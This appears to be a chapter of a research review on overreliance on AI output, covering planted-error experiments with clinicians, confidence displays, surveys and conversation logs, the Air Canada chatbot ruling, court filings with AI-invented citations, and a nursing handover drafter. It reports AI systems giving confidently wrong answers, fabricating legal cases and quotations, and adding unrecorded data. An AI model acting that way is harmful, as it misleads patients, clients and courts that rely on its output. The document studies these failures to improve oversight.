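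The benefit that Kim and colleagues measured therefore depends on good links. If a product's links were broken or irrelevant, users could lose that benefit and still trust the product more than they should. The equivalent in an AI scribe is a link from each sentence of the note to the matching moment in the transcript. A clinician can check such a link in seconds, but only by reading the linked passage. The invented examination of the rash might link to the patient's own description of the rash, which would look like support at a glance.

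### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing adds a step that interrupts quick acceptance of an AI's answer. The software might prompt users for their own answer before showing the AI's, show advice only on request, or impose a wait. People who read the AI's answer first may never form an independent one. Answering first gives them something to compare with the AI's answer, so a disagreement can lead them to look again.

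Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before making their own judgement. Doctors did this too, especially when a language model's explanation came first.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's answers contained planted errors. People who kept fewer of the errors tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot. In the trip-planning task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while more careful users pasted one to three times and sometimes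 edited the text afterwards. These are correlations, so they don't show that making hasty users read the task first would make them more careful.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites direct tests of cognitive forcing, including a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which it reduced overreliance but people liked it less. Liu and colleagues add that it demands more mental effort and can lead people to reject good advice.

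The time lost to a forced wait is easy to underestimate because the wait applies to every output, not only the wrong ones. A 30-second wait on each of 25 notes adds more than 12 minutes to a clinician's day. A shorter wait may achieve nothing. In Zheng's own experiment, described below, participants had to wait 20 seconds after the AI's answer arrived before moving on, but the average participant spent at least 55 seconds on it. Every group had the same wait, so the experiment can't measure its effect, but a pause shorter than people's normal reading time gives most of them no extra reason to read.

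A vendor that adds an unpopular step may lose users and buyers to one that doesn't, even if the step catches errors. So it makes sense to reserve the step for the outputs that could do the most harm.

With an AI scribe, answering first can't mean writing the whole note, since that would defeat the purpose of the scribe. The software could instead ask the clinician one question before showing the draft, such as whether they examined the patient. It could then compare the reply with the draft and hold back an examination section that conflicts with it. This would take one tap and wouldn't depend on the clinician spotting the false sentence, but it would catch only the kinds of error the designers had anticipated.

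### Systems that ask questions

An AI can also ask the user to clarify a request before answering, but current models seldom do. In the puzzle task that Poelitz and colleagues studied, the models' error rate rose from zero with very specific instructions to 77% with vague ones. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of turns, and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Asking more often would presumably have prevented some of the errors.

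Zheng and colleagues tested how such questions affect users' checking afterwards. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip to New York, each with three firm requirements. Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The others answered two questions about their preferences before getting one.

Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke one requirement. For example, someone who needed a lock fitted within a week and had said they would install it themselves might be recommended a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the mistakes without looking anything up.

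| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Named the planted mistake when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |

(The difference in the last row could be due to chance.)

Acceptance rose by about the same amount for correct and flawed recommendations. Part of the rise was reasonable, because people who answered no questions got recommendations based on randomly chosen preferences and so had more to change. They made requests about matters of taste on 19% of recommendations, compared with 11% for people who answered questions.

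People who answered the AI's questions named the mistake in 23% of cases when it was in a part of the decision that the AI had asked about, and in 37% when it was elsewhere. Taste does not so easily explain this difference. Answering a question about installation seems to have made people feel that everything about installation was settled, including the deadline. Zheng and colleagues couldn't separate this effect from the appeal of a recommendation that matched the person's wishes, because real products combine the two.

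People who answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly from the other group's. A product team that surveyed users about trust could easily have missed the change in behaviour. Zheng and colleagues suggest that software should run extra checks on the parts of an answer it has asked the user about.

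People also left the flawed paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the specific mistake. They had nothing personally at stake, and people who had to live with the wrong lock might have been more careful.

### Errors planted in drafts and advice

Clinicians who check AI output are prone to automation bias, even though they have more expertise than these volunteers and a professional duty to find mistakes. Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms. When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases.

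Biro and colleagues (2025) tested human review of AI output, which many AI products now depend on. They gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit each reply before sending it.

On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians. Only one doctor dealt with all four. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports in its own summary that between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix each error properly, and that 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts went out unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe.

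Doctors sent more drafts with errors than they sent unedited, so some must have edited drafts without correcting the errors. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would count those drafts as checked.

The miss rate comes from 20 doctors and four errors in a simulation, so it's a rough estimate. The experiment measures how well doctors catch errors in drafts. It can't show whether drafts make replies less safe overall, because it had no comparison group of doctors writing replies from scratch, who would also have made some mistakes.

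In practice, clinicians discard many drafts, so the errors in those drafts never reach patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low use in live pilots, and that staff edited nearly every draft before sending it. These findings are consistent with the simulation, because staff who use few drafts may still miss most of the errors in the ones they use.

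Careful review can also take more time than an AI draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers there analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves. Doctors under pressure therefore have a reason to edit less.

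Wrong advice also affects diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors and left the recommendations unaltered for the rest.

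| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages appear to cover all six cases, which would make the effect of the errors look smaller. If the doctors given flawed advice did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, their first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the altered cases.

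The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so some of the gap reflects the loss of useful help. Doctors with no advice might also have missed some of the diagnoses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another simulated study, with 223 health professionals, that included a comparison with no AI. Correct AI support made accurate decisions far more likely, but wrong advice pushed accuracy below what the professionals achieved without AI, so some of the harm does come from following wrong advice.

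An experiment on mammograms found larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

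| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, experience more than doubled radiologists' accuracy, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. According to the review, the system was simulated, so the figures don't predict error rates in a working clinic.

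### Why reviewers miss errors

Errors were far more common in all these experiments than they would be in a good product. They affected 22% of the drafts in Biro's study, 30% of the later mammograms and half of one group's diagnostic cases. No experiment described here varied the error rate, but there is good reason to expect reviewers to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

A reviewer has to decide how odd something must look before it is worth querying. Let e be the share of items that are wrong, q the cost of querying a right item, and m the cost of missing a wrong one. The reviewer does best to query an item only if its appearance is more typical of wrong items than of right ones by a factor of more than

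((1 − e) / e) × (q / m)

If missing an error is ten times as bad as querying a correct item, and 22% of items contain errors, the factor is about 0.35, so the reviewer should query even items that look somewhat more like correct items than errors. If 2% contain errors, the factor is 4.9, and the reviewer should query only items that look distinctly wrong.

Suppose the reviewer feels some suspicion about every item, and that this suspicion follows a bell curve whose average is two standard deviations higher for wrong items. A reviewer following the rule would miss about 6% of errors when errors are common and about 42% when they are rare, with the same eyesight, knowledge and diligence in both cases. Biro's doctors missed two-thirds of errors even when errors were frequent, so this idealised reviewer is clearly too good, but real reviewers should also miss a larger share of errors when errors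 are rare.

Rare errors also weaken the habit of checking. A clinician who finds a mistake in every fifth note is regularly reminded that careful reading is worthwhile. If only one note in 50 has a serious error, weeks of checking may turn up very little. Dratsch and colleagues built up their system's credibility with ten correct suggestions, whereas a good scribe would supply hundreds.

Fluent, consistent text also lacks warning signs such as the contradictions that made Kim's participants more sceptical. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. There is better evidence that the effort of checking affects whether people catch errors. In a pilot test for Zheng's experiment, 21 people each saw one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and one that contradicted its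 source. Six found the broken requirement, which was visible on screen, but only one found the factual error, which required opening the source. The review of medical education also reports that people defer more to AI output when it is harder to verify.

Asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer is a weak check. In Liu's study, some participants who kept many errors had at first hesitated and asked follow-up questions, then accepted the answer. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors with plausible reasons, but an ordinary chatbot without that instruction may still repeat a mistake and justify it.

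The experiments offer little direct evidence that omissions are harder to catch than factual errors, although they should be, since an omission leaves no false sentence to notice. The four flawed drafts in Biro's study contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and doctors missed each at a similar rate. Four drafts are too few to show whether omissions are generally harder to detect.

### Training, highlighting and a second reader

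The reviewers in these experiments arguably had little help. Training is the usual remedy, and expertise does offer some protection. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, and according to the review of medical education, trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do. But a course on AI doesn't provide years of experience reading mammograms. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all taken such a course and still did much worse with flawed advice. Because the trial included no untrained doctors, it can't show whether they would have done worse still.

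The evidence for highlighting is more direct. In 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had AI training. Each doctor received six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a percentage and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The percentage was the average of accuracy ratings by three other language models from different families.

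The doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), a better result than most of the confidence displays produced with lay volunteers. One likely reason is that the ratings came from models other than the one that gave the advice, so they could expose errors that the original model would have repeated. Another is that doctors could work out a better diagnosis once they had a reason to doubt the first one.

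The interval is wide enough that the true benefit could be very small. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The results are averaged over six cases, so they don't show how doctors did when the traffic light was wrong. If all three checking models made the same mistake, a green light could make a bad recommendation more persuasive. The planted errors may also have been easier for other models to detect than the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own.

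A second human reader should catch some of the errors the first one misses, and Biro's results allow a rough estimate of how many. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) missed each error. If two of those doctors, chosen at random, had each checked the same draft, both would have missed the error 41% to 55% of the time. That is a real improvement on a single doctor, but it takes twice as much reviewing and still lets through about half the errors.

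This calculation assumes that the second doctor reads the draft as carefully as the first. In a real clinic, the second doctor may skim a note that a colleague has already approved, and the first may be less careful because someone else will check it later. Hiding the first doctor's decision from the second would remove only the first problem. A clinic could also have one doctor compare the draft's statements with the transcript while the other works through a list of what the note should contain. The list is meant to catch omissions, which two people reading the same fluent page could both overlook.

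## Surveys, interviews and records of real conversations

Interviews, surveys, saved conversations and browser logs give some idea of how people ask their own questions in ordinary use and decide whether an answer needs checking. In an experiment, volunteers answer questions that a researcher chose, usually in one sitting.

### Four readings of "85% confident"

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. The interviewers showed them mock-ups of a chatbot that answered questions about a medicine's side effects and gave its confidence as a percentage, a label or a phrase. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant.

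Some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

Suppose an AI scribe marks a 40-line note "85% confident". The four readings give the clinician different things to do:

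| Reading | What 85% would mean | What the clinician would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | The note has an 85% chance of containing no errors | Check it if an error could do harm |
| Share that is accurate | 34 lines are right and 6 are wrong | Look for the 6 wrong lines |
| Fidelity to the source | 34 lines come from the recording and 6 don't | Check those 6, and consider whether the patient's account was accurate |
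| Proof of checking | The system has already verified the note | Sign it |

On the first reading, a note contains 0.16 wrong lines on average, if errors are independent, while on the second it contains six. A product could compute a figure for any of the first three readings, so a user can't tell from the number alone which one the designers meant.

Several participants changed their interpretation of the score during the interview, so a designer can't solve the problem by finding the most common one. Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what the score represents and how the system calculated it, though they did not test such an explanation. A scribe's label might state that 85 in every 100 notes with this mark contain no errors.

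Participants also differed over what they would do with the confidence figure. One would use it to decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is sensible if the figure is calibrated. But the same person wanted 100% for anything to do with health, which no system could honestly offer, and said that a confident wrong answer would probably make them stop using AI. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, however, high confidence made only a small difference to how far people's trust fell.

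A sample of eight young people can show that these readings exist, but not how common they are. Clinicians may read the figure differently, since many already work with test results that come with probabilities.

### What people say about checking

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. The polling company YouGov recruited them from its online panel and matched the sample to the adult population on age, gender, race and education. Most of them (947) said they sometimes checked the chatbot's answers, while 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did.

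The middle group includes everyone from people who verify nearly every answer to people who looked something up once last month, so it shows little about how often people check. On a five-point scale, respondents on average agreed slightly that they often double-checked (3.41) and were close to neutral on whether they assumed answers were accurate unless proven otherwise (3.10).

The most common methods were looking for more information online, reading the sources that the chatbot gave and seeing what other people had said on the subject. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the rarest, along with comparing several chatbots. Yet many people said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident:

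| Topic | Called it important |
|---|---|
| Health or medical advice | 79% |
| Legal matters | 77% |
| Financial planning | 72% |
| Everyday information | 59% |
| Role-play, entertainment or games | 42% |

These answers are compatible. People may expect the product to show its uncertainty without being asked, may not know that they can ask, or may distrust the reply. In each case, few users will see a confidence figure that they have to request. It is also easier to call a warning important than to act on one.

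About 81% said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, yet 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy. People can report only the errors they noticed, so the 19% who reported none may include people who were misled and never found out.

### What saved conversations record

Biswas and Lin searched 98,007 real conversations for signs that users were checking the AI's answers. Some came from ShareChat, which collects conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public. The rest came from WildChat, whose users agreed to the release of their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs.

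A language model, Qwen3-30B, then sorted the replies. If a chatbot says an official notice gives Friday as the application deadline, "Where does it say that?" counts as checking, "The notice says Monday" counts as challenging, and moving on to the next step counts as accepting. The model excluded replies that did not engage with a checkable claim, leaving 368,644 pairs.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these pairs (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). One person reviewed 200 replies with each label, without seeing the model's choice, and agreed with 81% of the "accepting" labels, 89% of the "checking" ones and 92% of the "challenging" ones. If every reply wrongly labelled as accepting was a check or a challenge, the true rate would be about 40%. No second person coded the replies, so the study can't show how often two people would assign the same labels.

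Conversations varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five qualifying replies, users checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when the user had opened with a request for technical help (14.0%) than with a writing task (5.2%). People debugging software find out quickly when an answer fails, which may explain part of the difference.

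Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* reports a similar pattern in conversations with Claude. When Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or code, users gave fuller instructions at the start but scrutinised the result less. They were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. This is worrying for products that draft finished documents, but users can also run a program or correct a letter in another window, and those checks would not appear in the conversation.

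Hedged answers drew only slightly more scrutiny than other answers. Biswas and Lin found that when an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher. These are associations in ordinary use, where chatbots probably hedge more on difficult questions, so the wording may not have caused the extra scrutiny.

They also compared how often answers invoked authority and how often answers included something users could inspect. Software flagged 31.9% of answers for mentioning research, experts, reports or similar support, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A check of about 20 flagged answers suggested that a third of the flags were wrong. After correcting for this, answers that invoked authority outnumbered answers with an address by about 16 to 1. The real gap may be smaller, because the saved files can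 omit links that users saw on screen.

A transcript also leaves out most of the ways people say they check answers, such as opening a link, searching the web or asking a colleague. A user who verified an answer privately and moved on therefore counts as accepting it. Biswas and Lin also had to exclude answers that received no reply, so the rate omits anyone who checked an answer elsewhere and never returned.

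For these reasons, 28.7% probably understates how often people check anything at all. It is also a poor measure of how often they check well, because asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking even though it relies on the system that may have made the mistake.

### Failures that draw no complaint

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found a failure in 63% of them. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed.

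One type of failure, the "confidence trap", is a wrong answer that the model gives with complete confidence and the user accepts. In another, the model answers a different question from the one the user meant, but plausibly enough that nobody objects. The most common type is the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly. It is harder to interpret because a satisfied user may also leave abruptly.

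The 79% depends partly on how short the conversations were. In 63% of the sample, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to complain about the reply. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to four newer models, including GPT-5.4. These models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. That result was close to inevitable, because the test used only single-message conversations with no user present to react.

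The labels also come from a model. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels when both worked from a summary of each conversation's features, and on 86% when they read the conversation itself. Two models can agree and both be wrong, particularly about what a user wanted. Still, even the 50% figure suggests that a team relying on complaints would miss a large share of failures. The clinicians also rarely gave feedback, commenting on fewer than one AI-written note in a hundred.

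### What people report and what they do

In the experiment with planted errors described earlier, Liu and colleagues used a browser extension that also recorded pauses and switches to other windows, which a transcript would not show. They asked participants afterwards how they had approached each task, so they could compare people's accounts with their actions.

To find patterns, the researchers cut each session into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to sort similar stretches into 154 groups. In 54 of them, the link with overreliance held up in data they had set aside for testing, and 18 of those had notably high or low overreliance. In the ranking task, for example, people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. People with low overreliance read its answer once and then did the ranking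 themselves.

Each stretch was given the person's score for the whole task, so the log can't show whether a particular paste introduced a particular error. The 15-minute limit may also have rushed people who would normally check. A log can record a pause, but not whether the person was reading, thinking or distracted.

People's accounts often matched their logs, whether they had copied long passages or edited carefully. The mismatch was in what they counted as checking. The researchers had given the chatbot eleven errors to include in its summaries. One participant with high overreliance asked it to summarize an article and wrote, "After a rough review, the summary content is basically consistent with the article."

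The participants who questioned the chatbot before accepting its errors typed messages such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They could truthfully say in a survey that they question what a chatbot tells them, and Biswas and Lin's method would probably count their messages as scrutiny. We can only tell that they ended up wrong by comparing their answers with the right one.

Both self-reports and observation therefore show that people check selectively. The survey figure of 94.7% and the transcript figure of 28.7% are compatible because they count different things. If every user checked one answer in ten, all of them would say that they check sometimes, but only 10% of answers would be checked.

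The survey answers conflict with experimental results on how well people check AI output. Nearly all the survey respondents had some confidence in their ability to judge accuracy, but when researchers plant errors, most people miss many of them, and so do doctors reviewing drafts. Respondents also named reading the chatbot's sources as one of their most common ways of checking, but in the experiment on sources, most participants never opened a link. One of Warren's interviewees admitted that they probably wouldn't follow a link when in a rush. If a hospital asks its clinicians whether they check AI-written notes, most will probably say yes, but the hospital will learn little about how many errors get through.

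### Doubts that a percentage leaves out

All this research treats an answer as either right or wrong. In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue that many important doubts in professional work are of a different kind. They accept that a doctor can use a figure such as a 70% chance of bacterial infection, but they object to quantifying every doubt.

Delacroix and colleagues' main example is a patient who visits often with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse. Software could give a probability for each medical condition, but the doctor also has to decide whether to ask about abuse directly, given the risks of disclosure, and what to write in the record. More data might show whether the patient has an infection, but it would not settle these questions, because competent doctors can interpret the same situation differently and professional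 standards change. The researchers call this hermeneutic uncertainty, meaning doubt about interpretation. It includes ethical uncertainty, which arises because values are unsettled.

They add that most confidence figures come from groups of past cases, while a doctor treats one person with a particular family and history. They also fear that professionals who see only the doubts that software can quantify will get worse at noticing other doubts. This could be true, but the paper is a conceptual argument and includes no measurements of this.

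The software might suggest giving the patient more time to talk, because the pattern of visits could have causes at home, instead of showing a percentage. Software for teachers marking essays might separate comments on technique from comments that depend on a disputed interpretation. Delacroix and colleagues want professions to develop these ways of expressing uncertainty themselves. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would agree on when the software should raise possible abuse and in what words, and would revise both with experience.

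The practical reply is that software needs a clear signal to decide whether to show a prompt and whether to send a case to a colleague or let it through. A clinician with 25 notes to sign can't reflect open-endedly on each one. People could also start to ignore vague invitations to think more broadly, as they do other standing notices. Delacroix and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, since organisations usually adopt AI to save time and collective deliberation takes time. They respond that in medicine, teaching and law, this deliberation is part of doing the job well.

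Their own proposal also needs something to trigger the prompt about possible abuse. The prompt will sometimes appear when there is no abuse and sometimes fail to appear when there is. If abuse is rare among the patients screened, most of the prompts could be false alarms. Somebody has to measure these errors and decide how many are tolerable, which is hard to do without a number, even if the doctor never sees it.

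The critique is stronger when applied to what appears on the screen. A doctor who sees "Domestic abuse: 30%" still doesn't know whether to ask, how to ask safely or what to record. A short prompt that clinicians have written and agreed on could include those instructions and still give the workflow a definite step. A trial could compare the two by counting how often doctors raise the subject and asking patients afterwards whether the conversation helped.

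## Case reports of errors that reached a decision

Court rulings and hospital reports sometimes show what happened after somebody accepted a wrong answer, because their writers had to work out who relied on what. Surveys and logs rarely include this information. For each case, it helps to ask what the system got wrong, what its users knew about its limits, which control should have caught the error, and who was held responsible.

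### Air Canada's refund rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused because its actual policy ruled out claims after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

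The only hint of a problem was that the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to the policy page, which contradicted the answer. The ruling mentions no notice that the chatbot might be wrong. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask about the size of the discount, but there was no evidence that the employee explained the rule on late claims.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives told customers, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because it treated part of the airline's own website as a separate legal entity. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that it had not explained why the policy page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one against the other. He found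 that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. (The fares and taxes he lists actually give damages of C$670.88, because two of his sums are each out by C$10. People also make errors that nobody catches.)

Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a disclaimer in them would have helped. The airline also didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The wrong answer may have come from a language model or from a badly written or outdated script. A script would have given every customer the same wrong rule, so one comparison with the policy page would have exposed it. With a non-deterministic system, the airline would have needed repeated tests, or a chatbot that displayed the policy's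 own wording instead of paraphrasing it. A complaint finally exposed the error. Nearly three months after the conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* imposed a $5,000 penalty on them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, lists ten invented decisions in that case. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the judge found bad faith partly because the lawyers had made false and misleading statements to the court.

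Charlotin's database grew from 712 rulings in December 2025, a figure reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,184 by 10 October 2026. Most concern people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. New cases may have slowed, since *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that worldwide numbers fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may be checking more, models may be inventing less, or courts may have become less inclined to write about fabrications.

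Not all of these rulings imposed sanctions. Of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers, Vaquill counted 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a payment. The median payment was $3,000. In Canada, a separate database lists 284 decisions. About 42% ended in a warning, 35% had no recorded sanction and 23% led to a severe sanction, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

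The heaviest sanctions can fall on clients as well as lawyers. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York entered default judgment against a company because its lawyer kept filing false citations, including one in his written explanation of the earlier ones (Mondaq, *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation*). In June, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In November, the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over an AI-assisted submission full of mistakes (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

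Reports of these cases seldom record what warnings the software displayed, and judges no longer give much weight to the question. A Louisiana lawyer had a clearer warning than a software footer when his law clerk found invented quotations in a draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He fined the lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse".

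The obvious control is to look up every citation. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers software that compares citations with more than 18 million in its own collection and flags any it can't find. This control doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a citation looks odd, but it catches only one kind of mistake. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a company's breakdown of 3,609 errors, which the table sets beside the check that each would need:

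| Error | Share of recorded errors | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 53% | Looking up the citation |
| The case exists but the brief misdescribes it | 26% | Reading the case |
| The quotation is false | 20% | Searching the case for the words |
| A higher court has overturned the case | Not counted | A citator, which tracks later rulings |
| The argument harms the client | Not counted | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

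If these shares are typical, looking up each citation would miss nearly half the errors. But they probably overstate the share of invented cases, because a nonexistent case is the easiest error for an opponent or a judge to prove.

Courts hold the lawyer who files a document responsible for checking it, whichever product wrote it. An Illinois bankruptcy court said that no lawyer should use generative AI for research without verifying the results, as quoted in the National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*. In April 2026, a federal appeals court considered errors by a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a legal research assistant, and warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases. It also mentions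 a new Florida rule under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

The court that imposed the six-month suspensions said lawyers who discover an error must immediately tell the court and their opponents, and explain where it came from. It suggested it might have been more lenient if the suspended lawyers had admitted using AI and apologised when they first corrected their filing.

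### Errors in the rulings themselves

Judges can make the same mistake, and then the invented material becomes part of the court's decision. A federal judge in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law on teaching about diversity in an order that cited a non-existent appeal ruling. The order also misidentified the parties, made up passages of legislation and attributed sworn statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The judge described the errors as clerical and said the draft should never have entered the court's records.

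The judge's review was the safeguard, but it evidently didn't prevent a draft from becoming an official order. A filing system that required a recorded approval and a citation check for every order would have made this harder. In October 2026, the appeals court vacated a later injunction in the case and reassigned it to another judge. Charlotin also lists an arbitration award that a Quebec court annulled in April because the arbitrator had relied on nonexistent authorities.

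In all these cases, responsibility fell on whoever issued the text as their own: the airline on its website, the lawyer in a filing or the judge in an order. None of these rulings penalised the company that made the model. But the courts expected much more checking from lawyers than the Canadian tribunal expected from Moffatt. This makes sense because Moffatt was asking an airline about its own rules, while a lawyer has a professional duty to the court and can look up the cases. A company can't assume its customers will verify what its chatbot tells them. It may be able to leave professionals legally responsible for checking, as NHS England does with AI scribes, but they will still miss some errors.

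### A temperature that nobody recorded

At the end of a shift, nurses write a handover document for each patient so that the next nurse knows what has happened. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts these documents at three hospitals in Taiwan. The hospitals' software retrieves the patient's data and sends each type of data to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with its own prompt. The model drafts the sections, and the nurse reviews and edits them, then clicks "Confirm".

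For vital signs, the model was prompted to list recent readings, including temperature, in chronological order. During early development and testing, it sometimes added an average body temperature that was not in the record. Even a correct average can mislead. For example, readings of 36.8, 39.2 and 37.1°C have an average of 37.7°C, which would hide the patient's fever.

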